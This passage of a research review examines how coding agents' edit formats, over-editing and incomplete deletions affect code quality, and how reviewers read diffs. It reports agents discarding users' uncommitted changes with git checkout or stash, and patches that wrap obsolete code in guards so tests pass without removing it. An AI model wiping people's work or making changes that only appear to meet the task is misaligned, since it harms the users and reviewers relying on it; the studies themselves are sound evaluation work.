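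Elision means replacing real code with a placeholder such as `# rest of the function unchanged`. In a whole-file rewrite, the harness writes the placeholder to the file and the real code is lost. In a strict search-and-replace edit, a placeholder in the old text causes a rejection because the file doesn't contain it, but a placeholder in the new text can silently delete code.

Aider tested this in 2023 with 89 tasks built from large Python files. Each task required the model to move a method out of its class and into a separate function, which meant writing the whole method again. The edited file passed only if it was valid Python, the original class had shrunk by about the size of the method, and the new function was about as large as the old method, so a function containing only a placeholder would fail.

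| GPT-4 Turbo's format | Tasks passed | Tasks with placeholder comments |
|---|---|---|
| Search-and-replace | 20% | 12 |
| Unified diff | 61% | 4 |

An older GPT-4 model improved from 26% to 59%, even though 28% of the files were too long for it to read. Aider's developers suggest that models write more rigorously in a diff because the reader of a diff is usually a program. Telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000 lowered scores.

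Replacing less code with placeholders can explain only part of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement with unified diffs. It passed about 36 more tasks than with search-and-replace, where only 12 tasks had placeholders. At least two-thirds of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from more edits applying correctly.

There seems to be no similar test of elision in current models, but whole-file experiments set upper limits. A file with missing code would not have counted as correct in Davineni's test, so elision affected at most 2.4% of Sonnet 5's rewrites. By the same reasoning, the limit for DeepSeek-V3.2 in the *AiXapply* test is 8.4%. The actual rates could be much lower, since both figures include every other kind of mistake.

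Some editing systems use placeholders on purpose. A large model writes only the changed code, with comments such as `// ... existing code ...` in place of the rest, and a smaller model produces the full file. *No One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) lists misread placeholders among the risks. The smaller model may also copy a placeholder into the finished file, which *AiXapply* counts as invalid output.

A forgotten placeholder can be worse. Under the rules in *AiXapply*, leaving code out between two quoted passages means that the small model should delete it. Take this snippet for `users.py`:

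```python
        if not check_active(user):
            process_user(user, False)
            continue
```

The small model's instructions are to delete the warning. If the large model only meant to skip that line, the small model can follow those instructions perfectly and still remove code that should have stayed.

### The risk in copying a whole file

A whole-file rewrite gives the model a chance to make a mistake on every line. Suppose that it miscopies any given line with probability 0.01%, that this risk is the same throughout the file, and that each mistake is independent of the others. The chance that a 1,000-line file survives intact is

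0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905

About one rewrite in ten would therefore change at least one line by mistake. If later rewrites never repair earlier mistakes, the chance that the file is still intact after 20 rewrites is 0.9999^20,000, or about 14%.

In a search-and-replace edit with three context lines on each side, the model copies six unchanged lines into the new text. The chance that it copies all six correctly is about 99.94%. The model also copies them into the old text, but a strict harness would reject the edit if the model made a mistake there.

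Davineni's results help show how realistic the 0.01% error rate is. Assuming ten tokens per line, Sonnet 5's rewrites averaged about 930 lines, so its 97.6% success rate implies an error rate of at most 0.0026% per line. At that rate, it would rewrite a 1,000-line file without an error about 97% of the time.

The same calculation for Gemini 3.7 Flash implies about four wrong lines per file, far fewer than its 921-line diffs contained. The model must have changed large parts of the file at once, which badly violates the assumption that mistakes are independent. The formula therefore can't predict how much of a file a model like this will change.

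### Content loss over many edits

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested whether documents stay intact through a long series of edits. They asked a model to make a change and then, in a new session, to reverse it. For example, it might split an accounting file by type of expense and then merge the parts again. A perfect model would restore the original, so after ten such pairs of edits they compared the document with its first version.

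The study tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, mostly by having them output whole files. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73.1% and GPT-5.4 kept 71.5%. But 17 of the 19 models preserved Python files almost perfectly. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Each task required a substantial transformation, so a model could lose content by sorting or converting it incorrectly, as well as by miscopying it. Models did much better on Python than on other documents, which suggests that results for those documents are a poor guide to ordinary programming.

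Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. This lowered the final scores by six points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The result is weak evidence about edit formats because the models mostly used the tools to rewrite whole files. They also had to process two to five times as many input tokens, which may have hurt their performance.

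No published experiment seems to isolate how the edit format affects content loss over long runs with current models. Davineni's test of Sonnet 5 comes closest to a direct comparison, but it covers single changes, mostly to one file. A better test would give the same model the same series of edits in each format, then count how many lines it damaged that should not have changed.

### When the user edits the same file

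Suppose an agent reads `users.py`, and its user then changes the age limit on line 8 from 16 to 18. If the agent rewrites the whole file from its earlier reading, it changes the limit back to 16. A search-and-replace edit to the call on line 5 would preserve the user's change.

The final diff may not reveal this loss. If the user hadn't committed their edit to Git, the reviewer's diff compares the agent's file with an older version that also contains 16, so the line looks unchanged.

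A harness can prevent this by refusing to overwrite a file that has changed since the agent last read it. The check has to be in code, because an instruction alone doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. OpenCode's tool description warns the model that an edit will fail if it edits a file without reading it first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that enforces the rule.

Such conflicts could be common. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users had made changes in 59.0% of a collection of real coding sessions. They then built SWE-Touch, a test in which a simulated user edits the code while the agent works on it. The edit looks plausible but conflicts with the task, and the simulated user insists it is right. If the edit is no longer in place when the agent returns to that code, the test tries to apply it again,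 up to three times in all.

These edits lowered the average resolve rate by 7.7 points across nine models and 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 90 runs examined more closely, agents removed, replaced or otherwise worked against the user's last edit in 64 and kept or extended it in 25. The sample had roughly equal numbers of successful and failed runs, so 64 in 90 isn't an estimate of the usual rate.

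Working against the edit was generally right, because the edit was deliberately wrong. Agents solved the task in 46 of those 64 runs. Keeping the edit was a more common cause of failure. Tan and colleagues examined 526 failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved without interference, and the user's mistake was still active at the end of 63.3% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 had revised or removed the edit in 79.3% of its failed runs, compared with 15.4% for MiniMax M2.5.

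To remove an edit, Opus 4.8 typically used `git checkout` or `git stash` and then rewrote the code. Used on a whole file, either command removes every uncommitted change in it, including good ones, although `git stash` keeps a copy. SWE-Touch doesn't measure this loss. The average resolve rate was 75.0% with helpful user edits and 75.1% without them, but that score doesn't show whether the edits survived.

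The test can't compare edit formats either, because every agent worked through the shell. An exact search-and-replace tool would at least have rejected an edit whose search text included code the user had since changed.

### When an agent gives up after an error

Rejected edits don't damage the file, but an error from the editing tool may still lead an agent to abandon the task. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a temporary fault in which two tool calls failed and later ones worked normally. Agents could end the run by asking a person for help.

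| Model | Gave up after the editor failed first | Gave up after the shell failed first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 of 15 runs | 0 of 87 runs |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 of 9 runs | 0 of 93 runs |

All ten of these runs ended without any change to the code. The other six models never gave up under this fault.

Chen and colleagues point out that the results don't prove that the editor's failure caused the agents to stop. Which tool failed first depended on what the agent had been doing, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. The 14 runs that continued after an editor failure all produced a change, and eight passed the tests. Four of the 14 tried the editor again, and three of those passed. The other ten switched to shell commands, and five of those passed.

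## Do agents change too much, or leave in code they should remove?

Agents do both. Many models rewrite much of a short function when it needs only a one-line repair. In whole projects, agents' patches are more than twice as long as developers', though most of the extra length is tests and documentation. Agents also tend to keep old code that a developer would have deleted. Three studies from 2026 measured both problems by examining finished changes, so rejected edits don't affect their results.

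### Repairs with a known smallest fix

Over-editing means changing more code than the task requires. It is hard to measure because there is usually no way of knowing how much the task requires. To solve this problem, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 working Python functions from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with correct solutions and tests, and used a program to put one or two small faults into each, such as `<` in place of `<=`. The smallest intended repair is to undo those faults. The functions average about ten lines, and no repair changes more than two lines.

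One task needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which checked the input, converted data types and resampled a curve. Both repairs passed the same five tests, so a benchmark that only runs tests would score them equally.

To measure the surplus, Zhu and colleagues count the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version of a function into another. They count in Python tokens, meaning names, keywords and symbols, and ignore comments and formatting. Dividing by the token count of the longer version gives a distance d between 0 and 1. If C is the broken function, G the known repair and M the model's repair, the excess is

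E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them, so d(G, C) is 0.01. If the model makes the same repair and adds a 24-token input check, it has made 25 changes and its version has 124 tokens. So d(M, C) is 25/124, or about 0.20, and the excess is 0.19.

That is close to the average of 0.195 that Zhu and colleagues found among repairs that passed the tests. The average covers 50 settings, many of them the same model with and without a reasoning stage. They then repeated the test with a few words added to the request, asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The results for five models without reasoning, and for all 50 settings, were:

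| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with instruction | Passed, plain request | Passed, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.129 | 0.082 | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 | 0.210 | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 80.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.285 | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| All 50 settings | 0.195 | 0.131 | 81.5% | 83.7% |

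The excess fell in all 50 settings, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them. In the 100-token example, an excess of 0.131 corresponds to about 15 surplus tokens instead of 24. Reasoning made much less difference. GPT-5.5's excess was about 0.30 with or without it.

Stricter wording can reduce the excess further. With Qwen3-14B, the excess was 0.123 after the plain request, 0.074 with the instruction to keep the original code, and 0.024 with a limit of three changed lines. The pass rate stayed at about 80% throughout.

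Asking a model for minimal edits helps, but it can still change many lines unnecessarily. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also puts known bugs into working programs and measures precision, roughly the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. When the prompt asked for minimal edits, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76.1% of the time, but its precision was only 39.7%. Without that request, its precision was below 20%. Letting models run the tests and try again helped them fix more bugs but didn't make their edits more precise. Claude Code reached only about 50% precision this way.

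### Does a smaller edit seem easier to review?

Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of repairs. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same function and passed its tests, and the developers didn't know which model had written each one. Where most of them preferred one repair, they found the one with lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%.

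This supports the measure well, at least on short functions. But the developers were acquaintances of the researchers, and they said which repair they thought was easier to review. Nobody tested whether they would catch more mistakes in the shorter repair.

A repair with a high excess is sometimes a reasonable alternative fix. In a separate check of 100 such repairs, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternatives, and four were unclear.

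The extra changes usually affect more than style. GPT-5.5 sorted 530 of the most excessive repairs by type, and five models largely agreed when they labelled a sample of repairs. About 64% of the 530 repairs added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task from scratch instead of correcting the existing solution. Another concern is that 35% changed the function's output or side effects, which could break other code that depends on it.

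### Testing each block of a patch

A long patch in a real project may be long for good reasons, so *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examines whether each part of a patch was necessary. The study, published by Microsoft researchers in November, covers 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI agent with 18 models. Of these, 6,728 come from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages.

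A program splits each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. It then undoes one block at a time, leaves the others in place and reruns the task's tests. If the tests fail, the patch needed that block. Suppose an agent makes this change to `users.py`:

```diff
             print("Warning.")
-            process_user(user)
+            process_user(user, False)
             continue

+        if user.age is None:
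+            continue
         if user.age >= 16:
```

If the tests check only that inactive users are processed with `False`, undoing the first block makes them fail, but undoing the second does not. Only one of the two blocks is needed, so the patch's necessity score is 0.5.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. The ratio was 1.09 without test files and 0.86 for code alone. The benchmark replaces test files before it scores a patch, so Goel and colleagues couldn't check whether the agents' test edits were needed by undoing them. They counted these edits, along with the unneeded blocks, as "extra edits", of which 61% were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting.

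Many of the added tests were useful. Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small artificial bugs into code that agents had changed, and the agents' own tests caught 68.1% of them. The project's existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the tests that decide the benchmark score caught 77.1%. A patch twice as long as a reviewer expected may therefore consist mostly of useful tests, although they still take time to read.

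The agents' code had an average necessity score of 0.887, compared with 0.864 for the developers' patches. These averages look high partly because a patch with only one code block automatically scores 1, and half of the developers' patches have only one block. Among patches with several blocks, agents scored about 0.75 and developers 0.73.

Little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Of 3,987 unneeded blocks, 154 (4%) came from steps in which the agent was exploring or testing an idea, and 83% came from steps in which it was writing the fix. A harness that deletes debugging statements before the agent finishes would therefore remove little of the unneeded code.

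The differences between models were larger than the difference between agents and developers. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. Three Gemini Flash models were the only ones that did significantly worse than developers.

On DeepSWE, where tasks usually involve building a feature, code made up 58% of the extra edits. Agents and developers again had similar scores, 0.797 and 0.785. Models that solved more of these tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

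### Why the comparison with developers changes sign

Benchmark tests don't check everything a patch is meant to do. By the rule above, a third of the developers' own code blocks counted as unneeded, including some that were plainly useful. To find these cases, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code. They ran each script on the full patch, the patch without the block, and the developer's version.

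This gave them two further ways to decide whether a block was needed, and the result depends on which one they use:

| A block counts as needed if undoing it... | Agents | Developers | Agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes the task's tests fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| makes the tests fail, or removes behaviour that the developer's version also has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| makes the tests fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

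The way the second rule is defined favours developers. A developer's patch always behaves like the developer's version, so every block in it that changes behaviour counts as needed. This is why developers score 0.970 under both the second and third rules. An agent gets credit under the second rule only if the developer made the same choice.

The third rule treats agents and developers alike, but it is too lenient because it counts any new behaviour as needed, even if nobody asked for it. Agents' code is probably about as necessary as developers' code on this benchmark, and a two-point lead for either side probably means little.

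The second rule is still useful for finding changes that nobody requested. Of the agents' blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests and that the scripts could check, 35.5% did something the developer's version also did, and 44.6% added behaviour it lacked, such as ignoring an error that used to stop the program. Only 11.5% had no visible effect, so a reviewer can't safely skip a block just because the tests pass without it.

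### Removing the surplus afterwards

Benchmark tests aren't available in ordinary work, so Goel and colleagues tried to clean up finished patches without them. In the self-audit, a model received its own patch, or in some cases one from a closely related model, and had to justify or remove each block. In pruning, a program undid each block in turn and left it out if the available tests still passed. These were either the tests the agent had written and run, or those plus the project's existing tests.

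These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, with the second rule above deciding which code was unneeded:

| Method | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Unneeded blocks found | Patches that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and existing tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Removing only what both methods reject | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

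Pruning finds more unneeded code than the self-audit, but the damage outweighs the benefit. With both sets of tests, it removed about 400 unneeded blocks and broke about 270 patches that had worked. It could run on only 2,495 patches, because most of the others had no test command that the program could reuse. The self-audit is much safer, though about a third of the code it removed was needed. Its results would probably be more useful as questions for a reviewer than as automatic deletions.

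Stopping the agent earlier barely helped. Goel and colleagues took patches that an agent had kept editing after its own tests first passed, and reverted them to that point. The necessity score rose only from 0.700 to 0.710, because most of the unneeded code was already there.

Rewriting the patch with a specially trained model may work better. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to shorten long patches and applied it to the output of four existing repair systems. Patches from one of them, SWE-agent, had averaged 691% more changed lines than the developers' patches. The rewrite reduced that excess to 25%, and 24 more tasks passed. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to shorten the patches without special training, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks.

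However, Luo and colleagues count tests as part of a patch's size, so their model's patches may be smaller partly because they lack tests that a reviewer would have kept.

### Old code behind a new guard

All of these measurements start from lines that the agent changed, so they miss old code that the agent should have removed but didn't touch. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) calls the habit of leaving such code in place "deletion avoidance". It is almost the reverse of elision, which loses code that should have stayed.

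Suppose the task is to stop warning about inactive users. A developer would delete the `print` line from `users.py`. An agent might instead add a parameter, `show_warnings`, that is off by default:

```python
        if not check_active(user):
            if show_warnings:
                print("Warning.")
            process_user(user)
            continue
```

An ordinary test passes because no warning appears. But the old line remains, and the next person to read the function has to work out whether anything turns it on.

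In their July study, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared developers' patches with those of five models, all using the OpenHands agent on SWE-bench Verified. On the 197 tasks in the comparison that all five models solved, the models left in place an average of 28% to 35% of the lines the developer had removed per task. Across all the developers' deletions in these tasks, the models edited the right file more than 92% of the time and the surrounding function, class or module about 70% of the time, but removed the exact line 45% to 52% of the time.

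These figures partly measure whether a model fixed the problem the same way the developer did. Under the study's definition, changing `process_user(user)` to `process_user(user, False)` counts as removing the old line, so a model that correctly fixed the same problem on a different line would seem to have missed a deletion.

In a second analysis, of what the models wrote instead, another language model, MiniMax-M2.7, sorted 2,358 patches by strategy and had to quote the lines that supported each label. Of the 1,703 patches that passed their tests, 29.0% kept the logic that the developer had removed and added a condition or bypass around it, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call "Guard-and-Go". In the most common form, the new condition handles the reported case, and every other input still goes through the old code.

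Of these passing patches, 61% were larger than the developer's. The share was 98% for GLM-4.6 and 33% for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Tests that check for removal

Ordinary tests rarely detect code that should have been removed, so Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote checks that fail if that code remains. They wrote these checks for 34 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted each task. Of the 136 attempts, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, but only 57 (41.9%) also passed the new check.

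The drop measures how much the original tests overlook, but it doesn't mean that 29 of the accepted patches were wrong. The new check searches the source for the lines that the developer deleted, without running the program, so it also fails a correct patch that has a valid use for those lines. The researchers also left out tasks whose existing tests already covered the deleted code, so the drop would almost certainly be smaller on SWE-bench Verified as a whole.

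### When deletion is the whole task

Agents might keep old code because they are also working on other parts of a repair. To rule this out, Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 real edits that only remove code. The model receives the complete file and a short request, and a program checks that the model removed the right code and changed nothing else of substance.

The tasks are deliberately hard. The median file has 1,551 lines, and every edit removes code from at least three separate places. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the 12 models, at 79.0%, and Qwen3-30B scored lowest, at 18.0%. In about 70% of all failures, the model left in some of the code it should have removed.

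The researchers then gave five models more and more help. Forbidding guards and other workarounds changed success by no more than 2.5 points in either direction. Pointing to the relevant functions added up to seven points. Only a list of the exact lines to delete helped every model:

| Model | Success, request only | Success, exact lines given | Target gone but other errors, request only | Target gone but other errors, exact lines given |
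|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 97.7% | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 87.5% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 80.5% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 56.5% | 20.5% | 26.0% |

The figures for Opus cover the 173 tasks for which it gave usable answers at every level of help.

When given the exact lines to remove, four of the five models almost never left any of them in. Their remaining mistakes were mainly removing everything on the list and then deleting more, or changing code that should have stayed. GPT-5.6 Sol made this kind of mistake as often as before.

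These are the clearest failures in the study because the models had a list of the exact lines to delete. With only a short request, a model could reasonably disagree with the developer about where a deletion should end. Some models already delete too much, so "delete more" would be bad advice for a model.

### Do these findings conflict?

Zhu and colleagues found widespread over-editing, while Goel and colleagues found that agents' code is about as necessary as developers' code. The results differ partly because a model that sees only one function can't tell which inputs the rest of the program might pass to that function, while an agent working in a project can look at the code that calls it. Without that information, an extra check may look sensible.

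The methods also differ in that undoing blocks can't reveal surplus code inside a block. If GPT-5.4's 60 added lines formed one continuous block with the fix, undoing the block would bring the bug back, and all of it would count as needed. Still, such surplus can't be large compared with developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified, because the median model changed slightly fewer lines of code than the developers did.

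Models can still over-edit when bugs are in project files. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* has a second set of tasks, nearly half of which have bugs in real project files of 110 to 1,222 lines. On this set, Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 77.8% and GPT-5.5 had 60.9%, although GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often. These bugs have small, local repairs, like those in Zhu and colleagues' tasks, so the kind of task may matter more than the length of the file.

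The disagreement about patch size is easier to resolve. Luo and colleagues examined 28 systems from the SWE-bench leaderboard and found that successful patches from the median system had 122% more changed lines than the developers' patches, or about 2.2 times as many. Goel and colleagues measured a similar ratio, 2.33, and found that most of the extra lines on this benchmark are tests and documentation.

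Luo and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' on whether instructions to keep changes small work. In Luo and colleagues' survey, systems with such an instruction produced patches about as large as those without it. On average, their patches were 209% larger than developers' patches, compared with 191% for systems without the instruction. But the systems also differed in their models and methods, and the people who built them may have added the instruction because their system wrote long patches. Zhu and colleagues gave the same models the same tasks with and without the instruction, so their study is much better evidence that the instruction works. It is still uncertain how well it works for agents in whole projects.

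Over-editing and deletion avoidance can occur in the same patch. For example, a guard around old code adds lines and leaves the old ones in place. If the tests pass with the guard and fail when a program undoes it, the guard counts as necessary. A patch can therefore have a perfect necessity score and still keep code that should have been removed.

Telling a model to keep as much of the original code as possible might therefore encourage it to put a guard around code that it should delete. Zhu and colleagues' tasks mostly require replacing a symbol or a value, so they wouldn't show this problem. An instruction to make the smallest change and also remove obsolete code would be worth testing.

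Training can reduce both unnecessary changes and incomplete deletions. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a small model, Qwen3-4B, for repairs that passed tests with few extra changes. On real Java bugs, which it hadn't trained on, its measured excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 while its pass rate stayed at about 7%. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained another small model on text that included 0.7% deletion examples. Incomplete deletions on CanItDelete fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, but about half of that drop was offset by a rise in edits that removed the target and damaged something else.

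### Is the edit format to blame?

None of the three main studies varied the edit format. Zhu and colleagues had every model return its answer as a single block of Python code. This resembles a whole-file rewrite on a small scale, and it makes rewriting the function as easy as correcting one line. A search-and-replace format might discourage such rewrites. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared models on real projects using patches from a single agent, OpenHands, and the extra help in CanItDelete changed only the prompt.

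Goel and colleagues did compare harnesses. They took tasks that the same model had solved in two of them and compared the necessity of its code:

| Benchmark | Harness | Models | Score | Score in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Code | 3 | 0.926 | 0.923 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Copilot coding agent | 1 | 0.903 | 0.910 |
| SWE-bench Verified | VS Code agent mode | 1 | 0.911 | 0.909 |
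| DeepSWE | Claude Code | 3 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| DeepSWE | Codex CLI | 6 | 0.787 | 0.794 |

The differences are tiny, which suggests that unneeded code depends more on the model than on the harness. But changing the harness doesn't always change the edit format. Copilot CLI's runs included both string replacements and patches, so a GPT model may have written patches there as well as in Codex CLI.

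Luo and colleagues come closest to comparing formats. They divided their 28 systems into those that output Git-style diffs and those that used structured formats such as search-and-replace. On average, patches from the diff group changed 227% more lines than the developers' patches, and those from the structured group changed 130% more, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. The difference in net lines added (added minus deleted) was barely significant, and the effect was negligible. As with leaderboard scores, the groups also contained different models and agents, so any difference can't be attributed to format alone.

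Experiments that hold the model fixed have measured other things. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) compares whole files, search-and-replace edits and unified diffs by success, tokens and time. Cheng and colleagues compared formats mainly by whether the edited code passed its tests. Gemini 3.7 Flash made hundreds of unwanted changes when it rewrote Davineni's configuration files in full. It was also one of three models that left more unneeded code than developers did in Goel and colleagues' study. Both results could come from the model rather than the edit format, but Davineni didn't test Gemini with a smaller edit format.

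We therefore can't yet attribute over-editing or deletion avoidance to the edit format. A direct test could use Zhu and colleagues' 400 tasks and have the same model repair each function twice, once by rewriting it and once by search-and-replace.

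## How do people read diffs, and what do they miss?

People miss many of the defects in the diffs they read, and they miss more when the change is large. In one experiment, they found a defect less often when the file containing it came last. Separating unrelated changes, or showing the old and new code side by side, made no measurable difference to how many defects people found, though those experiments were small. Nearly all of this research used code written by people, so the findings may not hold for agents' changes.

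### What a diff leaves out

When an agent changes line 5 of `users.py` to `process_user(user, False)`, the reviewer's diff shows the new call and a few lines around it, but not the definition of `process_user`. The reviewer can't tell from the diff what `False` does or whether the function accepts a second argument.

A diff can leave out code that the change breaks. If an agent adds a required argument to `process_user`, the diff shows the new definition but not the calls in unedited files, which now fail because they don't pass that argument.

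Code can also depend on assumptions that the diff doesn't show. Line 8 compares `user.age` with 16, which works only if the age is a number. Suppose an agent edits another file so that users without a birth date get the age `None`. The reviewer sees that edit but not the comparison, which now stops the program with an error.

Deletion avoidance is hard to spot for the same reason. The diff shows the old code only if it is close to an edit.

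Reviewers also lack the reasons for a change unless the author explains them outside the diff. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) calls this lack of rationale and context the main challenge for reviewers.

In a large rewrite, a line that changes the code's behavior is visible but easy to overlook. If an agent restructures `process_all` and also raises the age limit from 16 to 18, the new limit is one changed line among many that do the same thing as before.

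### A changed line in a moved function

Suppose `users.py` has grown to include several other functions, and an agent has to move `process_all` to an existing file, `batch.py`. In most edit formats the model must write the function out again, and here it makes a mistake in the age check. Without imports and hunk headers, the reviewer's diff looks like this:

```diff
--- batch.py
+++ batch.py
+def process_all(users):
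+    for user in users:
+        if not check_active(user):
+            print("Warning.")
+            process_user(user)
+            continue
+
+        if user.age > 16:
+            process_user(user)
--- users.py
+++ users.py
-def process_all(users):
-    for user in users:
-        if not check_active(user):
-            print("Warning.")
-            process_user(user)
-            continue
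-
-        if user.age >= 16:
-            process_user(user)
```

The diff has nine removed lines and nine added ones, and it doesn't show that the two blocks are versions of the same function. The reviewer has to recognise this and then compare them line by line. In the eighth line, `>=` has become `>`, so the program no longer processes active users who are exactly 16. Tests with users aged 15 and 20 would still pass.

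A move-aware display matches the two copies of the function before it compares them:

```diff
 process_all moved from users.py to batch.py
             continue

-        if user.age >= 16:
+        if user.age > 16:
             process_user(user)
```

Git does something similar for whole files. If the agent had moved all of `users.py` to a new file, Git would normally have detected the rename and shown only the changed line.

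If the agent had copied the function exactly with a shell command, the ordinary diff would have been just as long and just as much work to check.

Brito and Valente (2021) built RAID, a move-aware diff display for GitHub. It looks for refactorings, which are changes to the structure of code that should not change its behaviour, such as moving or renaming a function. For each refactoring it finds, RAID adds a button to the diff that opens the old and new versions side by side, with any differences highlighted.

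Eight professional developers used the tool for three months. It reduced the median number of lines to review from 14.5 to 2 for moved code, and from 113 to 55 for code extracted into a new function. These figures measure the length of the display, and the study didn't test whether the developers found more defects. The developers clicked on only 29% of the buttons for moved functions, so many reviewers may never open the more helpful view.

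### Other ways to display a change

Some tools compare syntax trees instead of lines of text. GumTree, described in *Augmenting Diffs With Runtime Information* (2022), finds the smallest set of changes that turns the old tree into the new one and marks them on the diff. If `>=` becomes `>`, it can mark just the operator.

The smallest set of changes isn't always the one the programmer made. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024) cites experiments in which syntax-based tools helped professional developers understand complex changes, but criticises the tools for producing edits that don't match what the programmer intended.

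*Augmenting Diffs With Runtime Information* introduces Collector-Sahab, which runs a Java program before and after a change and adds to the diff a value that occurs in only one version. A similar tool for Python might reveal the mistake in the age check, but only if it ran the code with a 16-year-old user. *Deciphering Refactoring Branch Dynamics in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes RefDistiller, which compares two versions of a program to find mistakes in manual refactorings.

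The two most familiar ways to display a diff are a unified view, with removed and added lines in one column, and a split view, with the old and new code side by side. In *An Eye-Tracking Study on the Use of Split/Unified Code Change Views* (2023), 12 participants looked for bugs in two commits using both of GitHub's views. They seemed to have less visual strain with the unified view, but none of the differences between the views was statistically significant. With only 12 participants, a difference would have had to be very large to reach significance.

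In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew maps of a program's components and connections, and coloured whatever an agent had added, modified or removed. Twelve developers used the maps on their own projects for a week. They reported that the maps helped them notice unexpected restructuring and see whether a change had stayed within its intended scope.

The study had no comparison group, and the researchers planted no defects for the developers to find. Sahni and colleagues conclude that such tools are valuable mainly because they make developers more confident in their evaluation of a change. That confidence is a benefit only if the evaluation is accurate, which the study didn't measure.

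### The first file and the last

Reviewers often read files in the order the tool shows them. In more than half of the reviews described by Bacchelli (2022), the reviewer started with the first file, and almost 40% of moves between files went to the next one in the list. GitHub and many other tools sort files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect when a reviewer reads it.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position in a change affects which defects people find. They asked 106 participants to review a Java change with five files of similar length. One defect was a boundary error: the code used `> 2`, but the documentation required 2 to be included. The other was a missing `break` statement, which let the program continue into the wrong case. One defect was in the first file and the other in the last, and about half of the participants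 saw them in the opposite order.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The effect on the boundary error was statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the defect were 64% lower when it was in the last file. That figure refers to odds rather than probability; the share of people who found the defect fell by 25 percentage points.

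The effect on the missing `break` wasn't significant, but position may still have mattered. By my calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a 10-point disadvantage to a 28-point advantage for the first file.

Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet more than 70% said that position hadn't influenced whether they found each defect, so self-reports are a poor measure of reviewers' attention.

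Real projects show a much weaker pattern. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and checked whether the next pull request to change each file contained a bug fix for it. It did for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The study identified fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in commit messages, which is a very rough measure of missed bugs. Files late in the alphabet may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to review.

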